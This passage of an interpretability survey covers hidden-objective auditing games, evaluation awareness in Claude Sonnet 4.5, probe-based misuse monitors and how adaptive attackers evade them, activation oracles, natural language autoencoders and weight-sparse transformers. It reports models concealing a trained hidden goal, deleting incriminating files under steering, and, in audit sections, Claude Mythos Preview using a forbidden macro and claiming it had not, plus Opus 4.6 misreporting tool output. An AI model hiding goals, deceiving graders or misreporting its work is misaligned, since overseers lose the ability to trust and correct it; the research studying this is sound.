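Google DeepMind's team accepted that this style of work suited Lindsey's group, which had good research judgement and was often among the first to study the internals of a new frontier model. The group was therefore likely to find something interesting wherever it looked. The team did not expect most researchers to have these advantages.

### Anthropic's shift in 2026

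A year later, Anthropic's priorities had moved in the same direction. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had historically focused on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main practical aims were to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in its writing and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

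The team also continued some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training. It had begun to describe models' thinking at several levels of abstraction, instead of only breaking it down into small parts.

Research on methods also continued. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included work by participants in the company's fellowship programme on a new kind of sparse autoencoder. The October edition described an improvement to the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output of a calculation responds to a small change in each input. The original lens averages these tables over many positions in a text, but some positions are very noisy. For example, if nine positions each gave 1 and a noisy one gave −9, the average would be 0 and the signal would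 disappear. The new version groups similar activations, computes a separate table for each group, and learns to discard most of the groups that give poor results. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

Lindsey's first reason for the shift was that safety work now needed interpretability. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what a model had been thinking and what had influenced its decision. Anthropic also wanted to catch such behaviour during training and use, and to predict how training would affect a model's alignment. Google DeepMind's team had put more weight on its disappointment with ambitious research.

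Lindsey was also concerned that developers would learn less from reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These changes made it more urgent to develop methods for reading activations.

The simplest methods are more limited when a model doesn't write down its reasoning. In the shutdown investigation, the researchers used Gemini's written reasoning to decide which change to the prompt to try. If Gemini had weighed the two instructions without writing anything down, they would have had to guess at an explanation from its actions or look for one in its activations.

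## Model internals in safety audits and monitoring

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and other researchers, many of them at Anthropic, published a test of whether investigators could find a bad goal in a model. One group deliberately trained the goal into the model, and four teams who did not know what it was tried to discover it.

### A model with a hidden objective

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reused it a year later and describe how its makers had trained it:

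1. They trained it on text that included invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The imaginary paper listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models, which are the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but one was a dislike of advising people to see a doctor.
2. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

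The resulting model did whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. It also acted on preferences left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just 47 habits. An auditor could easily notice an odd habit, such as putting chocolate in a recipe where it didn't belong, but it was hard to find out what the habits had in common.

Three of the four teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they examined autoencoder latents, tried to elicit the objective from the model, and searched the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find the objective.

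Every successful team could search the training data, so the exercise did not show that interpretability was necessary. In later work at Anthropic, AI agents replaced the human auditors. They succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data but failed with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. An investigator can use a latent learned from those documents to directly find the passages that activate it, so the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a way to search the training data.

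Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a plain search could work very well. Agents given only the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents given all the training data did worse because they assumed that the fault came from later training and mostly looked there. Searching would be much less useful for finding a goal that no document describes, which worries safety researchers more.

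### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model in which nobody had planted a goal, before releasing it in 2025. The audit included 100 "honeypot" prompts, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on none of them. But in more than 80 percent of cases it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its perfect score might not reflect how it would behave in real use.

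Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, describes how the interpretability team looked for directions that represented this awareness. It used 14, from three sources:

- **Latents that grew during training.** The team compared the model with an earlier version of itself and picked four autoencoder latents that had become more active on tests of misbehaviour. Their labels included "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety".
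- **Latents found by hand.** Six more came from less systematic searches, such as looking at what was active when the model wrote about being tested.
- **Contrastive vectors.** The team ran the model on pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted one final activation from the other. This gave four ordinary steering vectors.

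The researchers then subtracted one direction at a time from the model's activations at every token and repeated the tests:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaved before | Misbehaved after | Claude Sonnet 4, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 5% for most directions, 8–9% at most | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
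| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. As a control, the team subtracted ten randomly chosen latents at the same strength as the selected ones. This reduced the mentions less and produced no misbehaviour, which is good evidence against the simplest objection, that any strong disturbance makes a model misbehave. The control is a better comparison for the selected latents than for the contrastive vectors, which the team did not scale to a standard length.

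A harder objection is that a direction may represent more than awareness of a test. Suppose that t is a direction for "this is a test", e is a direction for ethical behaviour, and a steering vector is their average, v = ½(t + e). Subtracting v then weakens both, so the misbehaviour that follows shows nothing about awareness. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, since the contrastive prompts did not mention good or bad conduct and the latents did not seem to represent it. That is reasonable but not decisive, because labels can miss part of what a latent does. In one honeypot, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for this model. Steering may have suppressed its ethical reasoning specifically, or it may have damaged its reasoning in general.

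The team also looked for an effect without altering anything, using 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. It excluded responses that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of the four latents that had grown during training predicted which responses were misaligned only slightly better than chance. This supports the idea that unspoken awareness affects behaviour, but suggests that it explains only a small part of that behaviour.

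The 8–9 percent is the highest result from 14 directions, at a strength the researchers chose to make the effects visible, so it is not the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The experiment still shows that a score of zero was too reassuring. It also gives some comfort, because Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved less than its predecessor on the honeypots.

Autoencoder latents did not clearly beat plain steering vectors. In another experiment, with longer conversations, Anthropic names two directions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour: a latent for "fake or suspicious content" and the contrastive vector for fictional and real scenarios. The contrastive vector required only two sentences, while the latent required a trained autoencoder. The latents' advantage was that researchers had found some of them by comparing two versions of the model, without having to guess the concept beforehand.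 In this case the concept was easy to guess because the model kept writing that it was in a test.

### Probes as monitors for misuse

An audit covers a few hundred or a few thousand conversations, but a monitor for misuse has to run on every conversation. Using a separate language model to read them all is expensive. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25 percent to the cost of running Sonnet.

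A linear probe needs almost no extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using open models. A probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

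The main difficulty is combining the scores of many tokens. The 2025 study compared probes that average over the whole prompt with probes that keep a running score:

running score = ½ × this token's score + ½ × the previous running score

The highest running score decides the result. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and only four in a row are harmful, each scoring 1 while the others score 0. The average is 0.004, which is below any sensible threshold. The running score rises to 0.5, 0.75, 0.88 and then 0.94 over the four harmful tokens. In the study, the averaging probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier tested. The running-score probe did better than a classifier that used 2 percent as much compute as the main model, but worse than one that used 9 percent.

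Google DeepMind met the same difficulty on a larger scale. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can look very like the ordinary work of programmers and security staff. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on other kinds, including prompts of more than 900,000 tokens on average:

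| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmful long prompts missed | Disguised requests missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, running score | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

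The averaging probe missed nearly every harmful request in long prompts. Taking the highest running score fixed this but caused many false alarms, because any of the many tokens in a long prompt could score high by mistake. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false high score, about 59 percent of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens would set off the alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose learns which tokens matter, averages their scores within windows of ten tokens, and takes the highest window average. Training a probe directly on long prompts would have given similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much.

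The weighted error looks low partly because a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, so a probe can score 2.64 percent while missing more than 40 percent of the disguised requests. This weighting makes sense for a product that receives few harmful requests. At a false alarm rate of 0.7 percent, a million ordinary prompts produce 7,000 false alarms. If the same traffic contained a hypothetical 100 harmful requests and the probe caught them all, only about one alarm in 70 would be correct.

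Companies use probes to choose which conversations to examine more closely. Kramár and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash only the roughly 8 percent of cases with the least certain probe results. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide and overlapped. It cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for every case. Google used the findings when it put probes into its public Gemini products.

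Anthropic's system also has two stages. In a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, a probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the two together would have refused 0.05 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1 percent to the computation for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 percent for the company's original system, and that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87 percent.

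Adding the probe mainly made the system cheaper to run. An intermediate system, with two ordinary classifiers and no probe, refused only 0.036 percent of real traffic but cost eight times as much to run as the one with the probe. It is less clear that the probe made the system safer. People paid to attack the system with the probe found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At their rate against the intermediate system, they would have found about 1.7, so finding one would not be surprising even if the probe made no difference to safety. But in tests on stored attacks, the probe and a separate classifier did much better together than either did alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The probe also wrongly flagged more harmless scientific questions.

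There is little evidence for Anthropic's argument that probes are harder to fool because attackers find a model's internal representations much harder to control than its output. According to the 2025 study, probes might do worse under direct attack because they are part of the model being attacked. Kramár and colleagues also report that their methods did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

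### Activation oracles

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study.

The researchers write a question with a placeholder in it, such as a question mark, and add the activation they want to examine to the oracle's own activation at that position:

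h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's activation, v is the one under study, and the bars stand for length. If h has length 10 and v has length 2, the formula stretches v to length 10 before adding it, so activations from different sources have a similar influence.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the tokens that had produced the activations. Training took ten hours on one H100 chip for a model with 8 billion parameters.

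They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, it scored 59 percent, compared with 52 percent. The best method that did not use internals was to write the start of a user's message, such as "The secret is", and let the model finish it. Oracles matched or beat this method on two of the three kinds of secret and did worse on the third.

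An oracle can answer correctly without revealing anything new about the model. If asked whether a film review is positive, it might reconstruct the review from the activations and judge the text, which anyone could have done by reading the review. The tests with secrets avoid this problem because the secret never appears in the text. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. With open models, the oracle answered about 14 percent of questions correctly, compared with 5 percent before its training. The models themselves could answer more than 80 percent, so the oracle missed most of what they had learned. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

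Oracles also fabricate answers. They weren't trained to express doubt, so they often answer confidently with little evidence, and the question itself can suggest what to fabricate. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their own oracles why a model had given its answer to a question about electronic locks, the oracle produced an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. Small changes in wording could change an oracle's score on a test by ten percentage points.

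### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026, needs no question. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but passes the activation through a written description instead of a list of latents. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. The two train together to reduce the error:

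loss = |h − reconstructor(z)|²

The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

This loss does not reward a description for being true or even readable. In early experiments, some pairs of models drifted into garbled text even as their reconstructions of the activations kept improving. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries of ordinary texts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries after the researchers asked it to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point in the text. The descriptions sound like plausible accounts of a model's thoughts partly because the models began by imitating these imagined ones, so plausibility is not evidence that a description is right.

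The researchers checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French. These changes reduced the quality of reconstruction only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the text carries most of the information.

A bigger problem is that the descriptions often make plainly false claims about the input. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to check individual claims. Researchers found these patterns in claims about the input and have to assume that they also hold for claims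 about what the model is thinking, which they cannot check in the same way.

A stronger test is to change the description and see how the model's output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment with the rhyme about the starving rabbit on Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the activations at the line break mentioned rabbits. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" in only about half of the attempts, and some of the lines made little sense.

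They also used the method to look for cases where a model is aware of being tested but does not say so. For each conversation, they produced descriptions at 50 random tokens in the model's responses and counted the model as aware if any description clearly referred to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware in more than 5 percent of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never wrote that it was being tested. In a comparison set of 50 real programming sessions, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

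Nobody can directly observe the model's beliefs, so the team tested the measure by changing things that ought to affect them. Steering towards "this is a test" raised the measured awareness, steering away lowered it, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it. The measure therefore seems to track the model's suspicion, but the percentages are not exact. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's own writing, apparently because the 50 tokens usually did not include the short passage where it mentioned the test.

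The most demanding trial again used the model with the hidden objective. AI agents had no access to its training data and could only talk to it and read the descriptions, but they sometimes found the cause of its behaviour. A typical successful agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found a description that called this a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the trial. They had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that linked them.

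This answers part of the doubt about the original exercise, with some reservations. The researchers had trained the autoencoders on general text without the Oxford documents, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already held that knowledge. A company auditing its own model could also start from a copy. The researchers also chose a layer where an earlier study had found the idea of reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not the bias behind them, so an auditor who didn't know which layer to choose might have missed it. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued.

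The method requires a description of about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token becomes impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens takes much less compute and gives a list of single words instead of a paragraph. It improves on an older tool, the logit lens, which converts an activation from a middle layer into scores for possible next tokens as if the activation had come from the last layer. The logit lens works badly in early layers, where the model may represent the same concept in a different direction than the last layer does.

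*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 Anthropic paper that introduced the new lens, corrects for the difference with one Jacobian table, J, for each layer. It covers the layer's effects on the final layer at the same token and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. The lens then computes:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the activation, W is the model's usual conversion from activations to token scores, norm adjusts the scale, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the last layer represents "fake" by the second of two numbers, while a middle layer represents it by the first. If the middle-layer activation is (3, 0), the logit lens does not detect "fake". If J moves the first number into second place, (3, 0) becomes (0, 3) and "fake" gets a high score.

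The researchers average over many texts to try to separate the words the model is generally ready to output from those it will output next in one particular text. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Experiments that removed these words suggest that they matter. When the directions found by the lens were suppressed, models still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning. In alignment tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing their directions could bring out harmful behaviour, much as in the earlier audit of Sonnet 4.5. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code.

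Because the lens only multiplies the activation by fixed tables, any invented story comes from the person reading its output. The output is a ranked list of words for every layer and every token, and someone who already suspects deception may notice "trick" and ignore the rest. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and the basic form of the lens can show only concepts that have a single token. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* adds that the lens shows which concepts are present but little about how the model computed them. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed attempt to replicate the method on GPT-2. GPT-2 is far smaller and older than Claude, so this may be stronger evidence that the lens doesn't work on some models than that it doesn't work at all. For monitoring, *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that the lens adds almost no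 overhead while a model is writing if it is used to check for only a small set of words.

### Recent audits and investigations

Anthropic's recent audits combine these tools. Auditors search many conversations with tools that need little compute, use more compute-intensive ones to find a possible explanation for a few of those conversations, and then check the explanation with a different method.

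Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". It seemed to have classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They tested this by searching for such examples, and found them.

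Opus 4.6 also misreported the results of its tools. In one test, the researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. They referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the finding that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while it read the problem, and they outweighed the calculator's result.

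In a more worrying case from the 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros in a task but used one anyway, and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. It wrote nothing about its reasons, but the descriptions referred to misleading the grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied similar behaviour in Opus 4.6 with a toy example. A user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often. Because the edit did not mention odd numbers, this is better evidence than the rhyme example that a description can capture a belief behind the model's choice. But the behaviour depended on small details of the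 prompt, and the team could not reproduce it on the version that customers use.

The same audit used sparse autoencoders to search training records. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, an automatic system flagged records in which a latent's activation was at or above the 99th percentile. The flagged records included cases of manipulation and of the model getting around security measures. In another case, a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. The label does not show that the model felt guilty, but an investigator can judge the model's conduct from the record.

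## Research that still aims at full understanding

In November 2025, the month before Google DeepMind's team gave up on complete reverse-engineering, OpenAI published a new method for pursuing it. Leo Gao, the first author, was also first author of the company's autoencoder study of GPT-4. This time he and his colleagues went back to small models. They trained networks with fewer connections to untangle, rather than starting with a finished network.

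### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to the whole residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, with only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model has less room to spread a concept across neurons or mix several concepts in one neuron, and researchers can follow each connection individually. Unlike building an attribution graph, this does not require a transcoder.

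Training works as follows:

1. An ordinary training step adjusts all the weights.
2. In each weight matrix, the training program keeps a set share of the weights, those furthest from zero, and sets the others to zero.
3. The program repeats this after every step. The share it keeps starts at 100 percent and usually falls to its target over the first half of training.

A zero weight can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough. The researchers also limited the activations so that about one in four was nonzero.

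The models were trained on Python code, and most had eight layers. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another requires the model to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave each node an on-off switch. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An algorithm then learned to switch off as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. A switched-off node is fixed at its average value over the whole training text, so it carries no information about the current input.

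Redwood's study of indirect objects had used averages over sentences written for the task. Such averages can preserve information that all the sentences share, such as the fact that they contain two names. Averages over general text don't preserve this information, so the new test is somewhat harder to pass.

On average over the 20 tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. The circuits were enough to do the tasks on their own, and performance fell severely when the researchers disabled only the circuit.

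The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it makes the model produce the matching closing mark.

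The circuit for nested lists determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, but its method leads to mistakes. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 (these numbers are invented). A flat list with one open bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1, and a nested list with two in ten gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. But a nested list with two open brackets in 40 tokens gives only 0.05, so the model will probably close one bracket too few. An unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake, because two open brackets in 12 tokens give 0.17.

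Both mistakes occurred in the full model as well as in the isolated circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. They may have failed for another reason, but the shared mistake suggests that the sparse model's method is not just a product of its unusual training.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day's work examining each in detail. Even in these circuits, the components had connections that the circuit didn't use. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections, of which the circuit used nine. The six channels of the bracket circuit had 283, and minor components that the researchers left out of their account had another 1,217. The researchers thought someone might be able to work out the quotation-mark circuit without knowing the task in advance, but probably not the bracket circuit. Full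 understanding would require working out circuits this way throughout the network.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of chosen tasks. It used two checks to test whether a weight has its own explanation. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers passed both, which was not true of dense models. This result depends less on choosing behaviours that are easy to explain, but it covers only what single connections mean, not how they combine.

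### Cost and bridges to ordinary models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues did not expect them ever to approach the efficiency of dense models, which rules out building a frontier model this way. At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and has simpler circuits, because more possible connections are available during training. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

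They also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" before every attention and MLP layer that convert each model's activations into the other's. Training rewarded accurate conversion. They also trained the sparse model and the bridges so that a computation that began in one model and finished in the other would match the dense model's final prediction.

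In a test with quotation marks, the researchers changed one channel in the sparse model from its value for a double mark to its value for a single one. When they sent this change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change made another pair of models treat a line beginning with "return" more like one beginning with "while", but the effect was weaker.

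These experiments show that the two models represent some of the same information in matching places. They do not show that the dense model uses the same circuit to process it, and both experiments used networks with only four layers. Gao and colleagues suggested either building a series of readable models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, or training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow subject such as deception. The narrow model could support a safety argument without explaining the rest of the frontier model, so part of this ambitious programme could become practical work.

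### Gao's case and the reply

Gao defended the goal of full understanding in a personal essay from December 2025, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each run gives one small clue, and the clues may mislead. He compared mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which lets the programmer inspect what the program is doing and often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thought this understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when it is unclear whether a model is scheming.

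He also wanted knowledge that would still apply to very different future systems. Developers who know why a safety method works, and not only that it has worked so far, have a better chance of noticing when a new model is about to break it.

Google DeepMind's team had turned to practical tasks partly because it wanted to measure progress reliably. Gao replied that ambitious research has good measures too. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values that a written explanation predicts and see how much worse the model performs. They can also test a circuit with causal scrubbing, which is stricter than the averaging test his own team had used. Every existing method scored zero on the strictest measures anyone had thought of, so researchers had to use weaker ones and gradually raise the standard. He admitted that this creates a bad incentive, because a harder test makes new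 results look no better than old ones. He asked the field to give more credit for rigour.

A score of zero shows how far the field is from its goal. As evidence of progress, Gao compared his team's circuits with the indirect-object circuit, which has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and omits the MLP layers. His team used roughly six channels and neurons to explain behaviours he considered about as complex. However, OpenAI had trained its models to be simple, while Redwood had taken GPT-2 small as it was. Gao acknowledged this difference and guessed that researchers could extend the method to existing models. He also wrote that randomly chosen neurons and connections were generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

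A commenter on the essay questioned whether "full understanding" was possible at all. The reply considered three versions of the goal:

- One person could know everything about the model. The commenter thought this impossible because AI systems absorb so much of the world's detail that no human mind could hold it.
- A person could answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But being certain of the answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturned it, which brings back all the detail.
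- A person could give answers that are not certain but much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this, but backup heads and negative heads had shown how hard it was in practice. A goal this modest also seemed to be pragmatic interpretability under another name.

The argument about hidden structure is a serious problem for Anthropic's old hope of proving that a model would never deceive anyone. It is less of a problem for Gao's plan to explain a network about as capable as GPT-1 and use what he learns on GPT-2. He had conceded that full understanding might be impossible. The commenter also liked most of the ambitious projects and thought many of their findings were more likely to apply to future systems, so the two disagreed more about what researchers could promise than about what they should do.

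Another commenter thought pragmatic methods might stop working once developers relied on them. If developers train or select models using a signal of deception, they favour models that hide the signal. A better understanding might let them correct the cause of the deception instead. Nobody has shown that ambitious methods would keep working if developers relied on them in the same way, but someone who accepts the argument could support practical work and still want others to aim for full understanding.

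### Parameter decomposition

Gao's essay also mentions parameter decomposition, which looks for simple structure in the weights of a network that already exists. It rewrites the weights as a sum of simple components and tries to make only a few of them matter on any one input. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

first output = x₁ + 2x₂

second output = x₁ − 2x₂

All four weights are nonzero, so the layer is dense, but its weight matrix is the sum of two components. One copies x₁ to both outputs, and the other adds 2x₂ to the first output and subtracts 2x₂ from the second. For the input (3, 0), the outputs are (3, 3) with or without the x₂ component, so explaining them requires only the x₁ component.

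In parameter decomposition, each component is a rank-one matrix, meaning it reads one direction and writes one direction. A real mechanism may need several components, so researchers also have to group them. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner recovered known mechanisms best by grouping components that matter on the same inputs. Mayner had expected better results from comparing how components affect the network's output. Researchers have applied parameter decomposition to a language model with 67 million parameters, which is still far smaller than a production model.

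### Small networks that are hard to explain

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, released *AlgZoo*, a set of small networks, as a challenge to researchers who aim for full understanding. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each performs a simple task. ARC thought the field had put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

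ARC defines an explanation of a network's success as an estimate of the network's accuracy, calculated from its weights rather than by testing it on examples. The explanation need not be simple enough for a person to hold in mind. To be useful, the estimate should be at least as close to the true accuracy as one made by testing the network on random examples with the same amount of computation.

ARC spent most of its time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence:

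| Numbers in the sequence | Neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Full |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The network reads the numbers one at a time and updates its two neurons after each. ARC built an ideal version by hand, whose neurons hold ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b) after it reads a and then b. For 3 and 1, these values are 0 and 2, which means the second number is smaller. The trained network works almost the same way, but its weights do not cancel perfectly, so it gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. ARC calculated this error rate from the weights. Estimating it by testing the network would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

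ARC also has a stricter test for full understanding, called surprise accounting. Each yes-or-no fact about the weights that the explanation depends on counts as one bit of surprise. For this network, ARC checked 14 facts about the signs and sizes of weights and made four comparisons between the resulting coefficients. It also found two near-equalities, each accurate to about one part in 2,048 and so worth 11 bits. The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits. An explanation is complete if this total is no higher than the amount of selection needed to find the network in training, and ARC thought 40 bits was plausibly about right.

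ARC checked the smallest network case by case, but the number of cases grows exponentially with sequence length. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work. Neither approach was enough for the 432-parameter network.

The researchers did find meaningful parts in that network. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest one. Others help compute what the maximum would be without one earlier entry, which is useful for the task. In the sequence 3, 9, 7, removing the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, while removing either of the other numbers leaves it unchanged, so 9 is the largest number and 7 is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build its own 22-neuron network, which was 99 percent accurate.

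This account covered five of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 had denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design. It also could not track the errors its approximations introduced. ARC said estimating the network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling would be a major research breakthrough.

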